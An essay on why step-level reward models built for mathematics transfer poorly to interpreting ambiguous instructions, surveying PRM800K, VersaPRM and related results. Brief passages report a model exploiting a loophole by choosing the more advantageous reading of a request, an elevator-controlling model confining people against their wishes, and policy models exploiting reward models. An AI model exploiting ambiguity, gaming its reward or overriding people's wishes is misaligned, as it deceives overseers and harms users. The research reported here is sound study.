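# Why step-level reward models built for mathematics transfer poorly to interpretive reasoning

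## How process reward models for mathematics are built, and what an interpretive step is

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model, called the policy model, that writes out its working before it answers. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns from one label for the whole response, usually whether the final answer is right. Researchers use both kinds to pick the best of many sampled responses and to provide rewards when they train the policy model further. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications in code, text, robotics and software agents, but the method developed mainly in mathematics, where someone can usually check a step and already knows the answer.

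Interpretive reasoning is working out what an ambiguous instruction, rule or text means. Neither convenience is reliably available in it, so a PRM for interpretive reasoning needs a substitute for each.

### Why score reasoning about meaning at all

Suppose someone tells an office assistant built on a language model, "Delete the old drafts from the shared folder before the client sees it." One assistant takes "old" to mean superseded by a later version, so it archives the superseded files and leaves the only signed copy in place. Another takes "old" to mean old by date and archives everything last saved before March. It leaves the signed copy too, but only because a colleague re-saved that file last week. The folder looks the same in both cases, so scoring only their behaviour would give both assistants the same mark, although the second will remove the wrong file the next time one that should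 stay has an old date.

That example is invented, but a model's actions do depend on how it reads a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. When the model heard of a lockdown against a deadly virus, it shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby and kept them inside for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. The rule had not changed, and He and colleagues attribute the behaviour to an implicit choice among several plausible readings, which nobody can inspect from the action.

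Sometimes a model makes its choice of interpretation explicit, and an overseer can then learn something from the written reasoning that the action doesn't show. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports a reasoning chain from a game scenario in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed two possible interpretations of the request and then picked the more advantageous one. Someone who saw only the move might have thought the model had honestly misunderstood the request.

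Tests of agents (models that act through software tools) mostly score outcomes. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fully specified, and the other contains a single reason to hold back, such as an ambiguous action or conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. For tasks that change something, the scoring combines a check of the log for critical actions with a judge model (a language model asked to label another model's output) that reads the final reply. This catches an agent that cancels a flight before raising its doubts, but it doesn't grade the agent's intermediate reasoning, which a PRM would score.

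### The PRM800K recipe

The best-known attempt to label reasoning step by step came from OpenAI in May 2023. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) compared outcome and process supervision on MATH, a set of competition-style problems whose final answers a program can check, and released their step labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Many later teams have replaced the human labellers with automatic methods, but Zheng and colleagues still describe human-labelled data of this kind as a critical foundation for those methods. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge, which the OpenAI team also faced.

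The team first trained its policy model, a version of GPT-4 with no training on human preferences, to write one step per line, so that line breaks defined the steps. The researchers showed the model a few worked examples, collected its solutions to MATH training problems, kept the ones that reached the correct final answer, and fine-tuned the model on those for a single pass. They intended the fine-tuning to teach only the format, not new skills.

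Human labellers then read solutions and gave each step a label. A step label is the judgement recorded for one step, and Lightman and colleagues define three of them:

- positive: the step is correct and reasonable;
- negative: the step is incorrect or unreasonable;
- neutral: the case is ambiguous, for instance because the step is subtly misleading, or is a poor suggestion that is technically still valid.

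The neutral label let the team put off a decision, since at test time it could count neutral steps as either positive or negative.

The written instructions for labellers, which use the words Great, Okay and Bad, are more concrete. A Great step is correct, fits what came before, and is something a smart person might reasonably try. The labeller must also be able to verify it within roughly 30 seconds. If the labeller feels they need paper and pencil, the step is Bad, even if it is true. An Okay step is correct but stalls, repeats an earlier line or adds nothing. A step is also Bad if any part of it contains an error, or if it is gibberish, a non-sequitur or a move into an obvious dead end. A sensible attempt that fails later can still be Great, because the team wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts.

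So a neutral label marks ambiguity about how good the step is, not about what the problem means. Labellers reported defective problems as bad and moved on.

In one record from the released data, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the solution restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked both steps neutral. The third step factorises 200,000 incorrectly, and the labeller marked it negative. The labeller also rated some alternative versions of that step, but went no further. The solution continues for thirteen more steps and reaches a final answer that is eight times too large. None of those thirteen steps has a label, although several are sound (one correctly counts the factors of 2 in 20!).

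The first-error rule is to label steps only up to the first wrong one, and to ignore the rest or treat them as wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose it deliberately, to keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both methods indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is. The rule also keeps the labeling work similar for the two methods, because a person without a final answer to check against can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake. The team expected easily checked answers to be scarcer in more complex domains.

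The PRM800K labellers had the final answer to each problem but not a worked solution. This suits mathematics, because a correct solution need not follow the textbook's, and a labeller who gets lost can refer back to the answer. Each labeller first had to pass a 30-question screening test by agreeing with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also inserted further solutions with known labels during the work as quality control. Both checks treat disagreement as the labeller's error, which is reasonable when the researchers can prove their label is right.

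The resulting training set holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the team kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. The team mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, which it could identify only because it had an answer key, a trusted record of each problem's correct final answer.

Training is the least exotic part. After the last token of each step (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the PRM predicts a single further token that stands for the label, and training raises the probability of the label that the human gave. Zheng and colleagues write the general form of such a model as

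$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into a number between 0 and 1. If the label $y_t$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, a standard training loss is

$$-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

The loss is small when the score is close to the label. The formula includes nothing after step $t$, so a later step cannot change the score of an earlier one.

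To compare whole solutions, the team scored each one by multiplying its step scores, which amounts to the estimated probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 give about 0.77. If one of those steps scores 0.1 instead, the product drops to about 0.08, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

### What the recipe achieved

Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model on 500 held-out problems. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from the policy model and checked the final answer of the solution the reward model scored highest. That answer was correct for 78.2% of problems with the PRM and 72.4% with the ORM. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the samples and uses no reward model, reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead widened as the number of samples grew.

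This comparison is imperfect because the ORM trained on a set ten times larger, drawn uniformly, while the PRM's set was weighted heavily towards convincing wrong answers. The team therefore ran a second experiment in which small reward models learned from identical sets of solutions and only the supervision differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied them. At every size of training set, step-level supervision did better than both labels from checking the final answer and whole-solution labels from the large PRM. This is decent evidence that the gain comes from the step labels. But the labels came from a model rather than people, and performance was again measured by whether the chosen solution ended in the right answer.

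The team also tested its large models on recent exams that were unlikely to be in the training data, sampling 100 solutions per question. The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 234.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
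| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM still performed well. On the three AP exams (American advanced-placement tests for school pupils), the ORM did worse than simple voting, so step-level training seemed to transfer better. But this transfer was from competition mathematics to calculus, physics, chemistry and more competition mathematics, and none of the exams had questions about what a passage means. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) acknowledges the limit: "It is unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math".

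### An earlier comparison, and a disagreement about mathematics

A few months before PRM800K, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that process and outcome supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without a reward model, the error rate was 23.5% for training on final answers and 22.3% for training on worked solutions. But among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions. One solution from the answer-trained model contains the false step "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the correct total of 12 face masks for a man who uses six a day for two days.

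Cases like that are the reason to score steps, so it matters how common they are outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect them to be more common there. They argue that in mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a label on the answer carries much information about the steps. Their ORM's results support this. Although it trained only on final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Lightman and colleagues instead suggest that MATH has, if anything, an unusually large share of solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

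The earlier team's expectation looks like the better guide for interpretation. An assistant working in a shared folder can do only a few things with each file, and quite different readings will often lead to the same action. If so, the final action is weak evidence of the quality of the steps, and an ORM for interpretation would not learn to judge step quality as a by-product in the way the GSM8K one did.

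The 2022 study also gives an early sign of how much step labelling depends on annotators agreeing. Its annotators had the full reference solution and only had to mark the first major mistake, if any. The team still discarded about 20% of the data because the annotators agreed poorly with others or had flagged the problems as ambiguous. In the evaluation, two raters checked each solution, and the 19.8% figure above is an average. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must see an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough, so on almost a quarter of these solutions to grade-school problems, one rater saw a faulty step and the other saw none. Dropping ambiguous problems is harmless if the aim is a better solver of word problems, but it would remove the very cases a dataset about interpretation needs.

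### Interpretive steps

A reading is one of the meanings that an instruction, rule or text can have in its context. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a similar notion in its prompt to models, which describes an interpretation as "a self-contained, precise reformulation of the question that clarifies scope, entities, and intent". The prompt also specifies that different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers. This condition is useful for filtering out paraphrases in question answering, but it is a little too strict for readings. The two assistants at the start did the same thing to the same folder, but their readings differed because they would have handled some other folders differently.

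An interpretive step is a step that proposes, supports, rejects or chooses a reading. Take the instruction about the shared folder again, and suppose the assistant writes out the following before it acts:

1. "Old" may mean old by date, or it may mean superseded by a later version.
2. The words "before the client sees it" favour superseded, since the purpose is to keep the client from reading text that no longer holds.
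3. One of the old files is the only signed copy.
4. So that file should stay.
5. Deletion is irreversible, so it is better to ask first, or to archive.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are interpretive. Step 1 gives two readings of the instruction, and step 2 supports one of them. Step 4 looks like a plain conclusion, but it rules out the reading in which the instruction covers every old file. Step 3 is a fact that anyone with access to the folder can check. Step 5 combines a fact about deletion with a decision about what to do while the correct reading is still in some doubt.

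A PRM800K labeller would find step 3 easy to judge, but step 2 is harder. Most people would probably accept it, but a labeller can't confirm it from the folder the way they can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Someone could object that the user only wants the folder to look tidy for the client, in which case a file from last year is clutter whether or not a newer version exists. That objection is plausible, and a labeller would need some basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

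A step label also applies only to written text. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written reasoning trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, so an assistant could write the five steps above and have chosen its action some other way. At best, a PRM for interpretation would reward good written reasoning about meaning. Showing that the action followed from that reasoning would require other evidence.

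The mathematical recipe takes these things for granted:

- Steps separate cleanly. One line holds one step, and a labeller can judge it given the lines before it.
- Someone can check whether a step is correct, and quickly. For PRM800K that meant about half a minute, with at most a calculator or a short search.
- Competent labellers agree, so that a mismatch with the researchers' label points to a mistake by the labeller.
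- The answer is known. The answer key steadied the labellers, picked out the solutions worth labelling and graded the finished PRM. For the shared folder there is no such key, short of going back to the person who gave the instruction.
- Errors do not heal. After a wrong factorisation the rest of the solution is not worth labelling. An assistant that starts out with "old means old by date" may still come across the signed copy at step 3, go back and change its mind.

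## Measuring how mathematical models perform in law, philosophy and history

The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on competition mathematics also did well on physics and chemistry exams, but those subjects involve a lot of calculation. Law, philosophy and history are a harder test, and they are the closest subjects to interpretive reasoning in standard benchmarks.

### Letting a PRM influence a vote

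Researchers usually test a PRM in a new subject by sampling many responses to each question from a policy model and comparing plain majority voting with a weighted version, which takes the answer $a$ with the largest total

$$W(a) = \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} \min_t r_{i,t}$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ of that response. Each response therefore counts for as much as its worst step. If every response counted as 1 instead, the result would be the plain vote.

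Suppose 16 responses to a law question include seven for option B, five for option D and four spread over other options. B wins the plain vote. If the lowest step score averages 0.3 for the B responses and 0.6 for the D responses, the totals are 2.1 and 3.0, so D wins the weighted vote. But if the PRM's scores don't distinguish good legal reasoning from bad, both groups will have similar average scores and B will win again. An uninformative PRM therefore tends to produce a gain near zero rather than a loss.

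### Results in 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They drew 150 questions per subject and removed duplicates, which left 145 in law and 149 in philosophy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated 128 responses to each question. The results below use 16 per question.

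The team gives the most detail on two mathematical PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic labels based on rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution to see whether they reach the right answer. The team also trained its own PRM, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects. The table gives each model's gain over plain majority voting in percentage points, with the equivalent number of questions in brackets.

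| Subject | Questions | Plain vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 62.40% | +4.80 (7.2) | +1.73 (2.6) | +6.47 (9.7) |
| Chemistry | 150 | 58.67% | +2.00 (3.0) | +1.46 (2.2) | +7.46 (11.2) |
| Physics | 150 | 58.53% | +2.94 (4.4) | +3.34 (5.0) | +6.34 (9.5) |
| Computer science | 150 | 55.80% | +0.33 (0.5) | +0.27 (0.4) | +2.80 (4.2) |
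| Law | 145 | 35.93% | +0.35 (0.5) | +1.31 (1.9) | +7.93 (11.5) |
| History | 150 | 49.20% | +0.20 (0.3) | +0.67 (1.0) | +1.47 (2.2) |
| Philosophy | 149 | 44.83% | +0.34 (0.5) | −0.13 (−0.2) | +4.30 (6.4) |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added about seven correct answers in mathematics, but little more than one across the 444 questions in law, history and philosophy combined. These gains include fractions of a question, probably because the team averaged over several draws of 16 responses.

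The mathematical PRMs did even worse when the team removed the vote and took the highest-scoring response. With this method, none of them beat plain majority voting outside mathematics, even in related sciences.

### How much of this is chance

The tables in Zeng and colleagues have no error bars, but a rough calculation shows how large a gain chance could produce. Both kinds of vote use the same responses to the same questions, so they differ only where the weighting turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If this happens on $n$ questions and each change is as likely to hurt as to help, the net gain will typically differ from zero by about $\sqrt{n}$ questions. A gain of more than about $2\sqrt{n}$ questions is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

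A difference of half a question in law or philosophy could easily be due to chance, and so could Math-Shepherd's difference of two questions in law. VersaPRM's gain of 11.5 questions in law is convincing if the weighting changed the outcome on no more than about 33 of the 145 questions, but the paper doesn't report how many outcomes changed. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain in mathematics is convincing only if the weighting changed about 13 outcomes or fewer. Even that gain is somewhat uncertain from this table alone, although plenty of other work supports it.

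The same uncertainty applies to the failures. With ten changed outcomes, chance alone would move the law result by about two percentage points in either direction, so the test could miss a small real benefit. Pooling subjects reduces this uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues group nine of them, with 1,309 questions in total, as not adjacent to mathematics. The five mathematical PRMs in their full results gained between 0.10 and 0.86 points on this group, or about one to eleven questions. All five improved, but they were tested on the same responses, so their gains are not independent evidence of a benefit. VersaPRM gained 3.31 points, or about 43 questions, which would be hard to explain by chance even if it had changed the outcome on a third of the questions.

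A mathematical PRM's scores may therefore still be weakly informative outside mathematics. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) measured how well such a PRM's score for a first step correlated with whether the solution was correct. The correlation was 0.199 on MATH, 0.184 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 0.157 on StrategyQA (commonsense questions). The paper presents this as evidence that the PRM generalises. The decline is small, but the correlation is weak even on MATH, where it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in correctness.

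### What training on more subjects recovered

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate up to 16 responses to each. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct answers, then looked for the first bad step in each response. Under the first-error rule, the team discarded everything after that step. They used the resulting 84,098 labelled responses to fine-tune a PRM already trained on PRM800K.

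The paper's abstract reports a gain in law of 7.9% for VersaPRM and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Both figures are percentage points over plain majority voting. The first matches the table above, but in the full results Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 0.35 points in law and Math-Shepherd gained 1.31, so the abstract probably names the wrong model. Either way, multi-domain training made a large difference in law, where VersaPRM gained more than it did in mathematics.

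The recovery was uneven, with VersaPRM adding more than eleven correct answers in law and about six in philosophy, but only two in history. The test material was also similar to the training material, since the questions came from the same benchmark and the same model wrote the responses to both. The overall pattern was similar when the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the test responses. When DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, answered the law questions, VersaPRM still improved on the plain vote, but only slightly.

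*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to LEXam, a separate legal benchmark. The researchers trained several kinds of reward model on MMLU-Pro data, including PRMs that, like VersaPRM, output only a score and generative PRMs that write a critique first. The generative PRMs did clearly better on LEXam. The comparison covers only two of the five policy models, because the others answered the questions too badly to be useful. Lee and colleagues also found that outcome reward models matched or beat PRMs across the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, so even a PRM that transfers may not be the best tool for choosing answers.

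### Finding the first error

A PRM can improve a vote by giving responses with right answers slightly higher scores on average, even if it often marks the wrong step as the error. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the VersaPRM training data for a stricter test. They divided the 84,098 responses at random, trained a PRM on 67,337 of them with every step label available, and tested it on finding the first error in 8,360 others.

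On responses that contained an error, the PRM identified the first one correctly 77.09% of the time. On responses with no error, it accepted every step only 36.40% of the time, so it raised a false alarm on nearly two-thirds of them. The overall measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two figures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 77.09 \times 36.40}{77.09 + 36.40} \approx 49.45$$

The paper's main subject, a PRM that learns only from whole-response labels, scored 46.01 on this data. Jia and colleagues also trained the same language model by the same method on PRM800K, and it scored 64.31 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematics. The gap isn't due only to the difference in subject, because people labelled the mathematical data and a model labelled the rest.

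Label quality probably explains part of the low score. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the responses had correct labels. The labelling model was also given the correct answer, while the PRM had to reproduce its labels without it. Errors in a legal response may be hard to notice without knowing the answer.

The 49.45 figure may also overstate how well the PRM performed. The data contain about 15 responses per question, so if they were split randomly by response, nearly every test question would also appear in the training set. The PRM could then have learned which answers to those questions were right. The figure also pools all 14 subjects, including mathematics and physics, so it doesn't show how the PRM did in law alone.

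### Why the gain disappears outside mathematics

Unfamiliarity with MMLU-Pro's format is not the main reason the mathematical PRMs transfer poorly. Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one mathematical PRM on the mathematics portion of their data and, separately, on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both versions saw the same format, but the one trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

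Legal and philosophical vocabulary could still be part of the explanation, because only the random sample contained any. However, a mathematical PRM can do well on computer code, which also looks very different from a competition solution. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, and used each to choose among eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, majority voting solved 15.6% of problems, the code PRM 18.7% and the mathematical PRM 22.6%. On HumanEval+, another programming benchmark, the figures were 81.5%, 84.2% and 86.0%. The mathematical PRM's advantage was smaller with a stronger policy model and vanished on one benchmark, but these results show that a PRM can work outside the subject it was trained on.

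However, Chen and colleagues built their PRMs on a language model with 72 billion parameters, while the mathematical PRMs in the law test had 7 or 8 billion and were built on models from 2023 and 2024. None of these experiments rules out the possibility that a mathematical PRM built on a much larger, recent model would do better in law.

Zeng and colleagues found that the underlying model mattered. When they repeated the multi-domain training on a PRM based on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, it performed worse than the Llama version, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. They also trained a version directly from the ordinary Llama model, without first training it on PRM800K's mathematical step labels. This version was worse at mathematics but about as good in other subjects, so those labels seem to have contributed little outside mathematics.

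This points towards missing knowledge. For example, a response to a law question might state that burglary at common law meant breaking into any building at night, when the rule required a dwelling. The next step may then apply the wrong rule without any logical slip. A PRM can only catch the error if its base model has learned the rule, and practice at checking algebra won't teach it. History fits this explanation less well, because it presumably depends on recall at least as much as law does, yet multi-domain training barely helped there. Perhaps up to 500 practice questions can't teach enough history to matter, but the gain was only two questions, so there isn't much to explain.

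Lee and colleagues trained separate PRMs on each of 14 subjects and compared them with PRMs trained on all 14. Score-only PRMs did much worse when trained on a single subject, even though every example was then on topic, probably because they had less data. Whatever the reason, the benefit of multi-domain training can't come entirely from knowledge of the tested subject.

The results only loosely fit the explanation most relevant to interpretation, which is that steps in law and philosophy are harder to check than steps in mathematics. Computer science has plenty of checkable steps, yet the two mathematical PRMs in the table gained no more there than in law. Transfer can also be weak between two kinds of reasoning that are both checkable. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM trained on 20,000 artificial examples of symbolic reasoning reached an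 average F1 of 19.2 at finding errors in mathematics, up from 4.1 before training.

Other studies of checkable tasks have mixed results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared PRMs whose step labels came only from mathematics with outcome reward models. The smaller PRM did better than the outcome reward models on code and worse on GPQA, and the larger one did the opposite. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Adding steps from formal planning problems to a mathematical PRM's training substantially improved its performance on non-mathematical benchmarks and barely changed its performance on mathematics.

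Missing knowledge and small models are therefore the best-supported explanations of the poor results in law. Uncheckable steps may also contribute, but MMLU-Pro is poorly suited to testing this because every question in it has a settled answer.

### A new subject and a missing answer key

The law results show that the reward models fail to transfer across subject matter. Although law involves a lot of interpretation, these results don't show how the models perform without an answer key.

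If an examiner turned the shared-folder instruction into a multiple-choice question about what to do with the signed copy, and marked "leave it where it is" as correct, the test would work exactly as it does for law. Researchers could sample 16 responses, weight the vote and count how often the result matched the examiner's answer. A PRM would get credit for favouring the examiner's reading, even if another reading was just as defensible. Without the examiner's answer, the two votes would still produce answers, but researchers couldn't tell which was better.

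The repair that worked in law also depended on having correct answers. The labelling model was given the correct answer before it labelled the steps, and its labels became far less reliable when Zeng and colleagues removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps. Someone repeating the exercise for ambiguous instructions could easily collect responses, but would have no correct answers to give the labelling model. Interpretation without correct answers is therefore probably harder than the case Zeng and colleagues measured, though hardly anyone has tested it.

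More recent work covers more subjects but still relies on answer keys. *GPRM* (2026) evaluates a PRM on a benchmark that covers science, code and instruction following as well as mathematics. The PRM scores 0.71 on the mathematics portion, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on GPQA. All three scores come from the part of the benchmark with verifiable answers. Zheng and colleagues' survey lists PRMs that score partial translations. This task is closer to interpretation because a translator has to decide what an ambiguous phrase means, but the scores also cover fluency and accuracy.

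We know of no 2026 test of a PRM on strictly interpretive tasks, where the steps choose between readings and no answer key settles the choice, though one may exist. Two papers on predicting court decisions come close. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the factors that affect a sentence. Some factors are objective, such as the amount of money at stake, and others require judgement, such as the defendant's attitude towards confessing. A rule, a human annotator or a judge model can score the factors. Training then combines that score with a reward for predicting the actual sentence.

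*JPO* (2026) trains a model to reason about criminal cases in four fixed stages. Most datasets of such cases record the facts and the judgment but not the reasoning in between, so a stronger model writes example reasoning for the first phase of training. In the second phase, the reward is

$$\mathcal{R} = \alpha R_{\text{legal}} + \beta R_{\text{structure}} + \gamma R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The three terms measure the quality of the legal prediction, whether all the stages are present, and whether the stages are consistent with one another. The last two are interesting for interpretation because they need no answer key, but reasoning can be complete and consistent and still rest on a poor reading of the law. Only the first term compares the result with what the court decided, and the person who sent the shared-folder instruction never supplied a comparable decision.

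## Dividing interpretive reasoning into steps

Someone has to decide where a step begins and ends before anyone can label it, and that decision determines what each score refers to. In mathematics, researchers have mostly been able to use the layout of the text to divide solutions into steps.

### How mathematical solutions get their steps

Lightman and colleagues had to train their policy model to write one step per line, but newer reasoning models often put blank lines between paragraphs anyway, so researchers can split the text there. *ConfSpec* (2026), a method for speeding up such models, defines a step as text that ends in a blank line. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which checks a model's confidence as it reasons, also splits at blank lines to keep each paragraph's logic together.

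The convention works fairly well because a line in a competition solution usually makes one claim, which depends only on the lines above it. It also works when a line is split in the wrong place. If a program splits the line "200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, since 200,000 = 2 × 10⁵" before the word "since", the first half is separated from its justification, but anyone can still confirm it by multiplying the factors.

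Other kinds of reasoning are harder to divide into steps. DeepSeek tried a process reward model (PRM) while developing its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons: "it is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning", it is difficult to judge whether a step is correct, and the policy model tends to exploit the PRM. The paper adds that these failures don't show that the approach can't work. It doesn't elaborate on the problem of defining steps, but philosophers of interpretation have worked on a closely related problem for two centuries.

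### Parts, wholes and provisional readings

The hermeneutic circle is the idea that understanding the parts of a text depends on understanding the whole, and vice versa. Mantzavinos's *Hermeneutics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to the philologist Friedrich Ast in 1808. In a later version by the philosopher Charles Taylor, the grounds offered for a reading "can only be other readings".

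Even the instruction "Delete the old drafts from the shared folder before the client sees it" contains words whose meaning depends on other parts of the sentence. Which files "old" refers to depends partly on what counts as a draft, and a signed copy may not. What counts as a draft depends partly on why the user wants the files gone, and the best evidence for that is the phrase about the client. An assistant that writes out its reasoning has to interpret one part first, so its first step will rely on readings of the other parts that it defends only later, if at all.

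The circle is not a logical fallacy, and it may not be unique to interpretation. The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, whose argument Mantzavinos summarises, used an example from astronomy to argue that scientists face the same difficulty. To test a hypothesis, they must separate facts from background theory, and they can do so only if other researchers agree on which is which. If he is right, competition mathematics is the unusual case. His argument also suggests that a labelling project could partly address the difficulty by telling labellers in advance what to treat as given, such as who the client is and which files the folder contains.

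That would still leave considerations whose effects on a reading depend on each other. Suppose the user complained last week that clients keep quoting outdated figures. Alone, either that complaint or the words "before the client sees it" might raise a sensible person's confidence in the "superseded" reading from 50% to 80%. Together they might raise it only to 85%, because both point to the same worry. Whichever comes first in the reasoning then appears to add 30 points, and the other only 5. A labeller who grades steps by how much they add would grade the same sentence differently depending on its position.

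An early reading is also provisional. In 1757 Georg Friedrich Meier proposed that an interpreter should prefer the meaning that does the author most credit until evidence shows otherwise. An assistant following this rule might first assume that the user has already set aside everything worth keeping, then drop that assumption when it finds the signed copy. Both steps are reasonable at the time, but because a PRM doesn't look ahead, the abandoned assumption keeps its original score. This is misleading if someone takes the score to mean "correct" rather than "reasonable so far". The first-error rule would be worse, because it could discard the correction.

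There is still some justification for scoring from left to right. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Hermeneutical circle*, held that readers interpret a sentence with expectations set by what came before, and a PRM has access to the same earlier text. Revision also has to stop at some point in practice. Inwood (1998), in *Hermeneutics*, asks whether the presuppositions that readers bring to a text make every interpretation endlessly revisable. Even if they do for literature, an assistant can no longer revise its reading once it has deleted the file.

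### The same text in three units and in seven

The assistant's reasoning about the folder, which the opening section set out as five steps, divides just as naturally into three units or seven:

| Text | Three units | Seven units |
|---|---|---|
| "Old" may mean old by date, | A | 1 |
| or it may mean superseded by a later version. | A | 2 |
| The words "before the client sees it" favour superseded, | A | 3 |
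| since the purpose is to keep the client from reading text that no longer holds. | A | 4 |
| One of the old files is the only signed copy. | B | 5 |
| So that file should stay. | B | 6 |
| Deletion is irreversible, so it is better to ask first, or to archive. | C | 7 |

Unit A contains two readings, a preference for one and a reason for it, so most labellers would probably accept it. In the seven-way division, unit 3 contains only the claim that the words favour "superseded". The reason is in unit 4, which a PRM doesn't have when it scores unit 3. A careful labeller would have to call unit 3 unsupported, even though the same words appear in unit A.

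After a similar cut, the factorisation could still be checked by multiplying the factors, even without the missing reason, but unit 3 has no support apart from the argument for it.

How a response is divided also affects its overall score. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every acceptable unit and 0.4 to the unsupported one. Multiplying the scores gives 0.9³, or about 0.73, for three units, and 0.9⁶ × 0.4, or about 0.21, for seven. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9 for three units and 0.4 for seven. Unit 3 would have been acceptable if the assistant had put its reason before its claim, so a PRM trained on the finer division might mostly teach the policy model to rearrange its clauses.

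Coarse units have a different drawback. Unit A includes a harmless list of readings and a debatable claim about the user's purpose. Someone who thinks the user only wants a tidy folder would accept the list but object to the claim, and a single label on unit A can't record both judgments.

### Cutting where the model hesitates

A more sophisticated method places the cuts where the policy model was unsure what to write next. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, define confidence as the probability that the model gave to the token it actually produced:

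$$c_i = p(s_i \mid q, s_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it. The researchers sampled 30 responses per question, found the threshold below which 2% of tokens fell, and divided the responses at those tokens. They took the 2% figure from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how much human thinking is effortful, which is a weak justification for a setting in a language model.

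The cuts fell in sensible places. Mathematical expressions made up under 4% of the tokens in the mathematical data but received 21% of the cuts, while line breaks received only 2.7%. In programs, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, the ordinary-language notes beside code, and nearly all of those comments described plans for the lines that followed. This is mildly encouraging for interpretation, because the model's uncertainty often coincided with text that stated a decision.

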